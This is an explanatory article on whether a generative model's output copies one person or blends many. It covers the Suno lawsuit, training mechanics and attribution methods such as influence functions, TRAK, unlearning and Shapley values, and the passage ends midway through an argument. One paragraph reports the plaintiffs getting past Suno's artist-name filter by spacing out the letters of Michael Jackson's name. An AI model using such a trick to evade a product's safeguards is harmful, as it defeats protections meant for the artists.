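# When a Generative Model's Output Copies One Person and When It Is a Blend of Many

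## What it means to copy one person or to blend many

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, audio or video after training on a large collection of examples, most of them made by people. The collection can include the writing, pictures, faces and voices of millions of individuals. Much of the output resembles nobody in particular, but some of it resembles a specific person. Artists, lawyers and engineers disagree about when such an output copies that person and when it is a blend, with features that come from many people and no dominant contributor.

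One song shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. Someone typed only "jason isbell" into version 5 of Suno, a commercial service that turns text into songs. Isbell is a six-time Grammy winner who sings Americana, a mixture of country, folk and rock. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, Suno returned an Americana track called "Paper Bell", a short description that mentioned fingerpicked acoustic guitar, and a picture of a paper bell in front of a church. The song is now part of a lawsuit against Suno by Isbell and, by the count in Houghton's *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (2026), 19 other named plaintiffs.

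### Four questions about one song

Determining directly whether "Paper Bell" depended on Isbell's data would require a leave-one-out test, comparing it with what the same model would have produced without his data in its training set. The result depends on how much data researchers remove. They call the portion they are testing the unit of training data, and it could be a single recording or Isbell's whole catalogue. Removing one track would probably change little, and the effect of any single unit tends to shrink as training sets grow, a finding known as attribution decay.

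The plaintiffs offer an argument instead of a test. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), they argue that the user supplied only a name, so whatever identifies the musician must come from how Suno built and trained its system. This is a good reply to anyone who blames the user, but it does not establish whose data shaped the output. The system could have connected the name with Americana through concert reviews, and the sound could have come from hundreds of other singers.

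A model can store a specific training item well enough to reproduce it exactly or nearly so, which researchers call memorization. The plaintiffs don't allege that the song repeats a particular item, and they state that none of their claims depends on it.

The plaintiffs hear Isbell's clear voice and country twang in the output, but they knew the prompt. Listeners who know his records and have not seen the prompt would give better evidence of whether people recognise him in it.

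The legal question is whether Suno has taken something that belongs to him. The plaintiffs rely mainly on the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their identity. They bring no copyright claim and say they own no genre or style, so a court could find for them without finding that "Paper Bell" repeats a bar of any recording.

A generated face can look like a real person's even if the training data included nothing about that person. Suppose a clinic asks an image generator for a smiling woman in her fifties to put on a leaflet. By chance, the face looks just like that of a librarian in the same town, and her neighbours recognise her at once. The training set contained no photograph of her, and the picture does not reproduce any training image. Whether she has a legal claim may depend on whether local law requires an intention to use her identity.

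Suppose a retired botanist drew most of the pictures of liverworts on the internet and posted several thousand of them unsigned. A student asks for a liverwort and gets a new drawing with the botanist's dotted shading. The drawing would have looked quite different without her pictures in the training set, yet nobody recognises her work in it. A claim about her identity would be weak, and a copyright claim would depend on how much the new drawing takes from hers.

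### What training leaves behind

Inside a model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training is a long series of small corrections to them.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model receives part of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. After enough training, the model gives "you" a high probability of following "Good morning! How are". Music generators can work the same way. The plaintiffs in the *Class Action Complaint* concede that Suno's exact design is not public, but they describe a typical one. One component compresses sound from 48,000 measurements a second to about 150 and expresses it as tokens. A second component is trained to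 predict the next audio token, with text about the recording supplied alongside.

A diffusion model, the design behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, is trained differently. The training program adds a known amount of random noise to a captioned picture, has the model estimate the clean picture from the noisy one, and adjusts the model slightly to reduce its error. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and applies the model many times, removing a little noise at each step.

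After training, a model needs only its weights to run. In *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Brando (2025) compares the result of training to a rubber sheet in many dimensions on which every training item exerts a small pull. The sheet's final shape reflects all the pulls but doesn't record which item made each one. Where training items are close together, particular ones can have an outsized effect, and the sheet may pass very close to or through them.

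### How a name steers the output

Models handle words and pictures as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images, voices or text so that similar things lie close together. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion rely on a component that places words and pictures in the same embedding space. Sobel (2024) explains in *Elements of Style* that the component's developers trained it on captioned images from the web, raising the similarity between each image and its caption and lowering it for every mismatched pair.

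A similarity score puts a number on closeness. The usual one, cosine similarity, measures the angle between two lists *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the score is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0, and the highest possible score is 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. A high score means only that two things are close in one particular embedding. An embedding built for faces may match two photographs of one man in different light, while a general image embedding may place two strangers in the same suit and pose closer together than those two photographs. Brando warns that no robust threshold on such scores separates an original work from a derived one.

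The model converts a prompt into numbers of this sort, which narrow the range of likely outputs. "A country song" leaves a wide range, which thousands of performers shaped. If training paired a name with recordings or pictures, using that name in the prompt can narrow the range much further, to outputs that may have been shaped mostly by one person's data. Very little data can be enough when the training concentrates on it. Sobel recounts how a Reddit user gave Stable Diffusion extra training on 32 drawings by the illustrator Hollie Mengert. The resulting model produced new compositions with her overall look.

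That look is a style, meaning the recurring manner of an artist, writer or performer, as distinct from any single work. Likeness means the features by which people recognise a particular person, such as face, voice or name. The fingerpicked guitar in "Paper Bell" is at most style, while a voice that listeners take for Isbell's would be his likeness. Others use "style" more loosely, and Sobel finds it applied to whole genres as well as to the attributes of one picture.

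A commercial product may not pass an artist's name to the model. In *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), writes that the company kept artist names out of its training metadata, and that when a prompt names an artist, Suno removes the name and substitutes musical characteristics. The plaintiffs' tests partly support him. When they entered "taylor swift", the service offered "Pop", "Country", "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop" instead. But when they put a space between each letter of Michael Jackson's name, they got two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk", whose lyrics mention the moonwalk and the glove.

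Some part of the product evidently connected those letters with the singer. But lyrics like these could come from text about Jackson, so they are weak evidence about whether his recordings shaped the sound. Leaving names out of the metadata doesn't settle the question in Suno's favour either. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, a statement about its training data, lists metadata transcriptions from large language models among the sources, and a machine-written description of a recording can be specific enough to identify one performer without naming anyone.

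### Drawing a sample and taking an average

A generative model draws samples from the range of outputs that training made likely, rather than averaging its contributors' work. Suppose a model trains on a thousand photographs of dogs, half facing left and half facing right. The average of those photographs is a blur with two faint heads, but the model will produce one dog facing one way. Another run starts from different random noise and may produce a dog facing the other way.

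A model can combine two sources without overlaying them. Sobel contrasts two ways of finding a midpoint between pictures. Mixing them pixel by pixel produces what looks like one photograph laid over another. Finding the point halfway between their positions in the model's internal space, and turning that point back into a picture, produces a coherent image with something of each.

Averages do occur inside a diffusion model, at the level of the single step. If the training set is finite, the best possible estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of the training pictures. Each picture xᵢ counts in proportion to

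exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

where x is the noisy picture and σ the strength of the noise. Take two pictures of one pixel each, with brightness 0 and 10, and a noisy value of 6. With heavy noise (σ = 10) the two count almost equally and the estimate is about 5.2. With light noise (σ = 1) the nearer picture takes nearly all the weight, and the estimate is 9.9995. The average narrows as the noise falls, and the process ends on one of the training pictures.

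A model that did this training exercise perfectly would therefore produce only copies of its training images. Actual generators behave differently, and the experiments in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) suggest that the results depend heavily on the network's design. With only 1,000 images of faces and standard settings, the model produced fairly realistic faces that matched none of the training images. When each part of the output could depend on too large an area of the noisy image, the model produced exact copies, and another design produced heavy blur. These were small models, far from commercial quality. Still, the same images and training exercise led to copies under one design and new faces under another, which is evidence against any general rule that generators copy or that they never do.

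### "Collage machine" and "only statistics"

Sobel argues that a generative model plainly reproduces something from its training data, and that the useful question is what it reproduces. In a 2023 lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, a group of visual artists called the program a "21st-century collage tool". Its defenders answer that the model stores no images and that its outputs are only similar to the pictures it trained on. Sobel thinks both sides are wrong to look for a technical fact that would decide the matter. A collage of magazine photographs is still a collage if the artist resizes the photographs or tints the whole thing blue, so the fact that outputs are only similar to the training pictures proves nothing. A laptop also stores photographs as mathematical representations, and nobody concludes that it holds no photographs.

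*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) gives a fairly exact description of how networks that work on an image through small local windows produce new images. It derives a formula that builds these images from local patches of the training pictures, mixed across scales and positions. On four standard image collections, the formula's predictions closely matched the trained networks' outputs, with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. "Collage" is therefore a reasonable word for what these small networks make. The word does not help the artists much, because the patches can come from a great many pictures and the result can be very different from all of them. Calling an image a collage also doesn't establish whether most of the patches came from one person's work.

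*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) rejects the claim that a model learns only statistical patterns, so that any copying must be the user's doing. It defines a model as having memorized an item when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the item. In one of its examples, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 reproduced long passages of a New York Times investigation with a few words changed. The paper also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who joked that a toothpick contains the same newspaper if one measures it at exactly the right point. The comparison fails because the person measuring the toothpick must already have the whole article to find that point, whereas the newspaper's lawyers supplied between a sentence and a few paragraphs and got back hundreds of words that they had not typed.

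Describing a model's weights as "statistics" is too broad, though not false, because the same weights can hold one article nearly word for word and also a general idea of Americana that no single singer shaped.

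## How researchers measure one person's influence on an output

Running the leave-one-out test directly on one person's data means training a second model without that data and giving both models the same prompt. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, write the effect of removing unit i on an output q as

Δᵢ(q) = V(q; θ₋ᵢ) − V(q; θ)

Here θ is the weights of the full model, θ₋ᵢ is the weights of the model trained without unit i, and V is the researcher's chosen numerical measure of the model's behaviour on q. Training data attribution methods estimate this quantity, or a stand-in for it, usually without the second training run.

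Many researchers use the loss as V, a number that is high when the model handles an item badly. Others generate the picture again with the retrained model and see what changed. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so a fair comparison gives both models the same noise. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, retrained small image generators from scratch without a random 40% of the training data, and the same noise still produced very similar pictures. So if removing a much smaller, targeted share changes a picture a great deal, the change is probably not an accident of retraining.

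The direct test is hard to use because it requires so many training runs. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) ran it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes. Leaving out one class at a time took almost 207 hours of training. At that pace, leaving out one photograph at a time would take more than a century, and commercial generators are far larger models trained on far more pictures.

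### The influence function

In the 1970s statisticians worked out how to estimate the effect of one observation on a fitted model without refitting it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the technique to modern machine learning.

Suppose the training set has n items, and write L(z, θ) for the loss on item z when the weights are θ. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible. At that point the average loss is level in every direction, so its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, is zero. Now let one item z count slightly more than before, by an amount ε. The weights shift by some Δθ until the slopes balance again:

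H Δθ + ε ∇L(z) ≈ 0, and so Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which determines the direction in which training on z moves the weights. H, the Hessian, is a table of the average loss's second derivatives, which measure how sharply that loss curves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the gradient into a change in the weights. The change is large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and small where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the other items.

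Each item starts out counting for 1/n of the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the loss on the output q gives the influence function:

change in the loss on q ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The superscript T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the result is positive, the model would account for q less well without z, so z supported the output. If it is negative, the model would account for q better without z, so z worked against the output. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) interprets the signs the same way for text classifiers, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its answer.

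### A model that is only a mean

In a simple example, the model is a single number, θ, and the training data are nine 0s and one 10. The loss on each item z is ½(z − θ)², so the average loss is smallest when θ is the mean of the data, which is 1. Without the 10, the mean is 0, so the exact effect of removing it is to change θ by −1.

The gradient of the loss on the item with value 10 is θ − z, or 1 − 10 = −9. The Hessian is 1 and n is 10, so the influence estimate of the change is (1/10) × (−9) = −0.9. This is too small in magnitude because it still divides by ten items when only nine remain. Statisticians correct it by dividing by 1 − h, where h is the item's leverage, or how much the item determines its own fit. Here h is 1/10, so the corrected estimate is −0.9 / 0.9, which is exactly −1.

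The full formula also works on this model. If the output q is 10, its loss is 40.5 with the 10 in the training data and 50 without it, a rise of 9.5. The influence function estimates this rise as (1/10) × (−9) × (−9) = 8.1.

With 999 zeros and one 10, the mean is 0.01, and removing the 10 changes it by exactly −0.01. The estimated change is −0.00999. As the dataset grows, the estimate gets closer to the exact change, but the change itself shrinks toward zero, which is the simplest form of attribution decay.

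A person usually contributes more than one item. Suppose the data are eight 0s and two 10s, and one person supplied both 10s. The mean is 2. The influence function estimates that removing either 10 would change the mean by −0.8, so the two estimates add up to −1.6, but removing both actually changes it by −2. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) explain in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a whole group can change a model's weights a lot, while the influence function is accurate only for small changes. They add a second-order term, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

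### Where the formula fails in large networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. That holds for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Koh and Liang trained one on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For the 500 most influential images, the changes the formula predicted closely matched those from actual retraining.

The loss of a deep neural network has many valleys instead of a single bowl. Training normally stops before the bottom of any of them, and at the stopping point the loss can curve downwards in some directions, so H⁻¹ no longer describes how far the weights would settle. The Hessian H is also enormous, with a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers use compressed approximations, each of which adds error. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) found that on ordinary vision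 and language tasks, influence estimates predicted the results of retraining much less well than methods that train thousands of models on random subsets of the data.

TRAK replaces the network with a simpler model for which the leave-one-out formula is reliable. Near its trained weights, a network's output is roughly a linear function of those weights, so the gradient for each training item can describe that item. Each gradient is a very long list of numbers, which TRAK shortens by multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves the relations between the gradients. TRAK then applies a simplified version of the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression and averages the results over a few trained models.

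To test TRAK, Park and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they predicted the model's output by adding up the scores of the items in it. They then compared the predicted ranking of the subsets with the actual one, using a rank correlation they call the linear datamodeling score. On an image classifier and a language classifier, TRAK did as well as the method that needs thousands of models and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster.

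That success did not carry over well to image generators. Murata and colleagues used TRAK to pick the class of photographs that mattered most to each generated picture, and its picks agreed with retraining 11.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. A variant designed for diffusion models reached 60.9%. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, published in 2023, reports that for these models, design choices with no theoretical justification beat theoretically justified ones by a large margin. A sound derivation is therefore weak evidence that a method works on a modern generator, and most of the evidence has to come from retraining experiments.

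### Making the model forget its own picture

Because H is symmetric, swapping z and q leaves the influence function unchanged. To a first approximation, then, removing a training image has the same effect on a generated picture as "removing" the generated picture would have on the training image. Attribution by unlearning uses this symmetry. The researcher adjusts the weights to make the model worse at the generated picture, as if it had been a training image, while a penalty protects the rest of what the model has learned. The researcher then measures the loss on every training image before and after the adjustment. The images whose loss increased are the likely sources.

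This method requires one removal per generated picture instead of one per training image. It is still slow because every training image must be checked for each picture. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method took more than two hours per picture with a training set of about 100,000 captioned photographs, while the model made each picture in 21.5 seconds.

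The researchers therefore used the slow unlearning method to train a faster one. They generated 5,000 pictures, found the 10,000 training photographs most similar to each, and used unlearning to rank those photographs by influence. They then trained a small network to produce embeddings in which each picture lies closest to its highest-ranked photographs. With the trained network, the likely sources of a new picture can be found by an ordinary similarity search.

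Their test used 110 generated pictures. For each one they removed the training photographs that a method ranked highest, trained a new model from scratch and measured how much the loss on the picture rose. A bigger rise means that the method had found photographs the picture really depended on. With 4,000 photographs removed, the results were:

| How the photographs were chosen | Time per picture | Rise in loss (thousandths) |
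|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 3.47 |
| TRAK | 3.76 minutes | 7.05 |
| Similarity in a general image embedding (DINO) | 11.6 milliseconds | 8.06 |
| Unlearning, improved version | 2.28 hours | 10.70 |
| Embedding trained on unlearning results | 18.7 milliseconds | 9.35 |

Plain visual similarity did better than TRAK here, though it is an imperfect guide. Koh and Liang had already found that some training images of a handwritten 7 made their classifier less likely to recognise another 7. The trained embedding is much faster than the slow method, keeping most of its accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation. Wang and colleagues also built a version for Stable Diffusion, but retraining that model took too much computation, so they could check only whether the fast method agreed with the slow one. If the slow method is wrong about Stable Diffusion, the fast one will make the same mistake.

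Serrà and colleagues found that the original unlearning method did little better than chance at identifying influential training images when they tested it on their own small generators. For each of 20 generated pictures, they removed the 2% of training images that a method ranked as most influential, retrained the generator and regenerated the picture from the same noise. They then compared the change in the picture with the change after random removals. Their score is the chance that a picture changes more after a method's removals than after random ones, so a method that does no better than random removal scores 0.5. The original method scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on three image collections. Their own version, which limits how much the model can forget and uses the same noise for every loss measurement, scored between 0.76 and 0.90.

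The two tests used different models, picture sizes and measures of change, and Serrà and colleagues say that the older method's settings are hard to tune. Each team also found its own method to be the most accurate, as developers usually do. A bigger problem is that the methods they ran mostly picked different images, and hardly any two shared more than 35% of their top-ranked items. In the newest results, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) report scores between 0.78 and 0.89 on the same kind of test in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, along with a distilled version that works in milliseconds. The tests that Serrà and colleagues designed still use small models that make pictures of at most 64 pixels a side, far below the scale of a commercial service.

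### Building a case with a known answer

Researchers can also test attribution methods by adding a known influence to a model. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Wang, Efros and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a little extra training on one photograph of an object or a handful of pictures in one style. Most of the styles came from groups of similar images on Behance, a portfolio site for artists and designers, and a small minority were those of single painters such as Alfred Sisley. Any picture the adjusted model then made from a prompt about the new object or style must have been influenced by the added images. The researchers repeated the extra training more than 18,000 times and generated over four million pictures.

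The task was to find the added images among a million others from the model's original training data. Standard image embeddings ranked between 19% and 55% of the added object photographs in the top ten, compared with a chance rate of about 0.001%. For styles, the range was 17% to 23%. An embedding designed to describe artistic style did worse than several general ones. Further training on the benchmark improved results for both objects and styles.

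Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training exaggerates the influence of the added images and that the original training data still shapes every picture, so the benchmark's "right answer" is only partly correct. When they added 1,000 unrelated photographs instead of a few related ones, performance on the benchmark no longer predicted performance on the new task (the correlation was 0.10). The benchmark is therefore a better guide to the Hollie Mengert case, where someone tuned a model on 32 of her drawings, than to the case of an illustrator whose work was a tiny part of the original training set.

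A picture may also take its subject from one source and its style from another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a watercolour of a dog, where one training image influences the dog and another the watercolour style. Their method runs the model twice on the same noisy picture, with prompts that differ only in the style or only in the subject, and compares the model's internal responses with those for each training image. In a test with coloured shapes, a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles had to draw a red triangle. The training image that the method ranked highest had the right shape 91.2% of the time and the right colour 90.8% of the time. An image counted as correct if it shared the feature, so the test shows that the method separates shape from colour, but not that removing the image would change the drawing.

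### Everything one person made

An artist who wants to know whether a generator drew on her work cares about the combined influence of all her images. The shortcut of adding up the scores for single images has the same flaw as the earlier example of the mean with two 10s.

Murata and colleagues instead make the full model forget a whole group. In the version for text prompts, they briefly train the model further so that it responds to prompts for the unwanted style as it would to prompts for the same subject in another style, while a second objective keeps its other responses unchanged. They then compare the full and altered models using a standard lower bound on the probability that each assigns to a generated picture. If the bound is much lower for the altered model, the forgotten group influenced the picture.

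They checked this on CIFAR-10 against ten models, each trained without one class. Their method identified the same most influential class as retraining for 72.7% of 2,048 pictures, compared with 66.2% for simple image similarity, and it took two hours, while retraining took more than 200. The best alternative, a gradient-based method, reached 71.6%, so the gain over it was mostly speed.

Artistic styles were harder. With 16 styles to choose between, the method picked the same most influential style as retraining did for 45.6% of pictures, compared with 33.8% for image similarity and 4.7% for unlearning the generated picture, which is below chance. The task was also simpler than real life, because every picture belonged to exactly one style. To save time, Murata and colleagues started from the published Stable Diffusion model instead of retraining from scratch, and left one style out of the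 further training. Both versions therefore kept anything the published model had already learned about that style, so the ground truth covered only the influence of the further training.

### Dividing credit between contributors

The leave-one-out test misses influence when two people's work is interchangeable. Suppose two photographers each supply equally good pictures of the same lighthouse. A model trained on either set, or on both, scores 10 for its lighthouses, and a model trained on neither scores 0. Removing one photographer's pictures doesn't change the score, so each photographer gets a leave-one-out score of zero, even though the model could not draw lighthouses without pictures from at least one of them.

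The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game, avoids this. It asks how much a contributor adds to every possible team of the others and averages the answers:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every team S that excludes contributor i, and v(S) is the score of a model trained on that team's data. Dividing by C(n − 1, |S|), the number of such teams of the same size, makes each team size count equally. The first photographer adds 10 to an empty team and 0 to a team that already includes the second, for an average of 5. The second photographer's average is also 5.

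With 258 contributors there are 2²⁵⁸ possible teams, and each would need its own trained model. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) avoids training these models. Its data are 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings by 258 artists, each with a caption that names the painter. To imitate a model trained on a given team, the researchers prompt the full model with only the names in that team and average an automatic rating of how attractive the pictures are. They do this for 700 teams, fit a set of decision trees that predicts the average rating from a team's list of members, and calculate the Shapley values exactly from the trees.

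To test the predictions, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 100 random halves of the artists and measured the actual ratings. Their method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.39 with those ratings. The correlation was essentially zero for leave-one-out scores and slightly negative for TRAK. Leave-one-out probably did poorly because removing one of 258 artists barely changes the average rating. When the researchers removed the top fifth of artists and fine-tuned the model again, the average rating fell by 7.7%.

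The shortcut assumes that what the model draws for "Van Gogh" would stay much the same if the other painters' work were missing, so it cannot detect what Gauguin's paintings contributed to a "Van Gogh". The scores also concern a property of the model as a whole, such as the average attractiveness of its pictures. They might help a company divide a royalty fund, but they do not identify the painters behind any one picture.

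### Text: influence and overlap

The influence function applies to text in the same way, with a passage of training text as z and the model's answer as q. Park and colleagues used TRAK to trace facts in a language model with 300 million weights. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. They used an approximate Hessian, and they searched only a selection of the training text because computing a gradient for every passage would have taken too much computation. In the larger models, the passages with the highest scores tended to resemble the answer more in ideas than in wording.

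OLMoTrace, a simpler tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches for long stretches of an OLMo language model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. The institute publishes this data, and the tool searches all of it, trillions of tokens, and shows the matching documents within seconds.

A text match between an output and a training document proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model would have written anything different without that document. If an answer contains "the patient should consult a doctor before taking", thousands of leaflets will match, and removing any one of them would change nothing. A search for matching text can also miss real influence, since an essayist's argument may have shaped an answer that puts it in entirely new words. Overlap is strong evidence of where the words came from when the model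 has memorized a long, unusual sentence that occurs in only one document.

### What a score can say about a person

An attribution score applies to a portion of the training data, so someone has to decide which portion represents the person. Lu and colleagues identify an artist's works by the name in the caption, which would miss all of the botanist's unsigned liverwort images. Murata and colleagues' method requires each image to be in a single group, so a concert photograph can't be grouped under both the singer's likeness and the photographer's work.

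A ranking puts one painter first even when a thousand painters influenced a picture equally, if only because of small errors in the estimates. Wang and colleagues, who built the fast embedding, point out that it learns only the order of the training images and loses how concentrated or diffuse the influence is. That information would distinguish a picture dominated by one person from a blend.

Percentages can also mislead. For one picture in the 2023 benchmark, Wang and colleagues adjusted the scale, which raised the top training image's score from 0.0002% to 34.4%. The 34.4% is the estimated probability that this image is the one they had added, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of the picture that came from the image. Outside the benchmark, nobody has added an image, so the percentage has no such clear meaning.

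Even a large, correct score shows only that the output depends on the person's data. It does not show that anyone would recognise the person in the output, or that the output contains anything the law protects. Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

The direct test is more feasible, however, for one claimant than for ranking everyone. To test whether "Paper Bell" depended on Isbell's recordings, Suno would need to train one new model without them, plus a few models that each leave out the same number of randomly chosen recordings, to show how much its songs vary anyway. Training a commercial music model even a few times is expensive, but ranking everyone would require a run for every recording in the collection. Outsiders could not run the test because they have neither the training set nor the code.

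## When no single person's data changes the output

Removing one contributor at a time is slow because an ordinary generator mixes all its training data into a single set of weights. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoided this by building image generators out of separate parts, so that they could switch off every part trained on a particular person's pictures. They found that when the training set is large, removing any one person's pictures usually leaves a generated picture almost unchanged. They infer that nobody can attribute such a picture to any one person in the training data.

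### A generator with removable parts

The generator is an ensemble of diffusion models that generate one image together. Each model is trained separately on its own selection of the data. At each step, every model estimates the image without the noise, and the ensemble uses the plain average of the estimates.

Every unit can be removed because each one goes to the same number of components and no two go to the same set. Suppose there are four components and six artists. Artist A's pictures go to components 1 and 2, B's to 1 and 3, C's to 1 and 4, D's to 2 and 3, E's to 2 and 4, and F's to 3 and 4. To get a generator that never trained on A's work, the researcher switches off components 1 and 2. Components 3 and 4 still cover the other five artists. The same method works for each of the six. With 22 components, and each unit going to 11 of them, there are 705,432 possible selections, so 22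 training runs are enough for that many removable units. Most of the ensembles in Dai and Gifford's *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier version of the study, had 22 components.

The researcher then draws the picture again with the remaining components, the same starting noise and the same prompt. Doing this for every unit in turn produces what Dai and Gifford call the picture's counterfactual universe. One of their ensembles trained on public-domain art by 744 artists, so each picture it makes has 744 alternative versions, one for each missing artist. The counterfactual radius is the distance from the original picture to the most different alternative:

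CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, yᵢ)

Here y is the original picture, yᵢ is the version without unit i, and d measures the distance between two pictures. If one removal moves the picture by 6 and every other removal moves it by less, the radius is 6. A small radius means no single removal changed the picture much.

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford calls this the first exact method for deleting data on a large scale, whereas earlier methods only estimated the effect. The deletion may not be exact for the artworks and some of the face photographs, because the ensembles worked on pictures compressed by a part of Stable Diffusion that may have trained on the same images. For faces, the researchers also trained their own compressor on separate photographs, which removes the problem there.

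### The radius shrinks as the training set grows

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on pictures from seven public collections of handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs of objects and animals, celebrities' faces, and art. The training sets ranged from 256 to 162,770 images. From each ensemble they generated 25 to 100 pictures and calculated the average radius. They measured distance both geometrically, by comparing pixels, and semantically, by comparing embeddings.

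Both kinds of radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law:

average CR ≈ a × N^(−b)

N is the number of training images, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in N divides the radius by the same factor, which is a measure of attribution decay. The fit had an R² of 0.85 for geometric distance and 0.59 for semantic distance, so training set size predicts how far the pixels move much better than how far the content moves.

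The 2024 version of the study estimates that the changes would be too small to see if the trend continued to 100 million images. That is an extrapolation to more than 600 times the size of the largest training set in the experiments.

In 16 of the 24 ensembles, each image was its own unit. Six ensembles trained on photographs of people, with all the pictures of one person as a unit, and two trained on artworks, with everything by one artist as a unit. The radius was significantly smaller at the largest size than at the smallest for all three kinds of unit. The results for whole people and whole artists matter most to a singer or an illustrator, but those units were small. The full set of celebrity photographs has about 20 pictures per person for 8,192 people, and the largest art collection has 50,000 works by 2,108 artists, or about 24 each. A well-known performer may supply far more than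 that to a commercial generator, though probably a smaller share of the total.

The researchers checked whether the decay was caused by their unusual design. They trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, one on each full set and one on each set with a single digit removed. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.

The decay might come only from each unit making up a smaller share of a larger set. To test this, the researchers divided the digits at random into 96 units, so each removal took away about 1% of the data at every set size. The radius still fell as the set grew from 256 to 8,192 images, so the shrinking share does not fully explain the decay. But a random 1% of the digits looks much like the other 99%. An artist's style is concentrated in her own work, so removing 1% of the data that is all her work could have a larger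 effect.

The decay also persisted when they trained on every image the same number of times, conditioned the ensembles on prompts or class labels, or switched to two other distance measures.

In a 2024 study, Dai and Gifford generated 3,731 digits, of which 14 had a radius of zero, meaning that removing any one unit of training data did not change them at all. They used only black and white pixels, since tiny shifts in shades of grey would otherwise make an exact match almost impossible. The 59,984 training digits were divided into 190 units, and each of the model's 20 components trained on about a tenth of the data instead of the usual half. Removing a unit therefore switched off only about two components, and for these 14 digits the other 18 produced exactly the same image. The 14 digits prove that completely unattributable outputs exist, but this ensemble made them easier to find.

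### Lookalikes that were not sources

People often identify the source of a picture by finding the training image that looks most like it. The researchers used the ensembles to check such matches. One ensemble, trained on 1,336 artworks, produced a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a painting from the 1400s that may be by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When the researchers removed Campin's work, the ensemble produced a significantly different picture. Another ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced a picture whose closest match was *View of Castel Gandolfo*, an 18th-century painting by Thomas Jones. When they removed all of Jones's work, the picture hardly changed.

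To measure how often a match is wrong, Dai and Gifford remove the matched unit, draw the picture again, and search for its closest match in the original training set, with the removed unit included. If the closest match is still the removed unit, that unit cannot have been needed for the resemblance. Removal can also disturb a match for unrelated reasons, because it switches off a large part of the ensemble, so they correct for this:

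false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that the match survives when the matched unit is removed, and p₂ is the probability that it survives when some other unit, chosen at random, is removed. If a match survives 45% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second, the false attribution rate is 0.5. In two sequences of 62 ensembles, one for digits and one for clothing, the rate rose almost without interruption as the training set grew.

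An artist who finds a near-double of her painting among a generator's outputs should not assume that the generator needed her painting to produce it. But the rate counts a match as false whenever the generator would have produced the same picture without the matched painting. If a generator had trained on two nearly identical views of Castel Gandolfo, it could still produce the same picture with either one removed, so the method could dismiss both matches.

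### From "nothing changes" to "nobody's"

Dai gives the reasoning in plain words in the MIT article: if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, the data didn't affect the output, and if this is true of every piece in turn, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. An output is attributable to a person's data only if removing that data would change the output.
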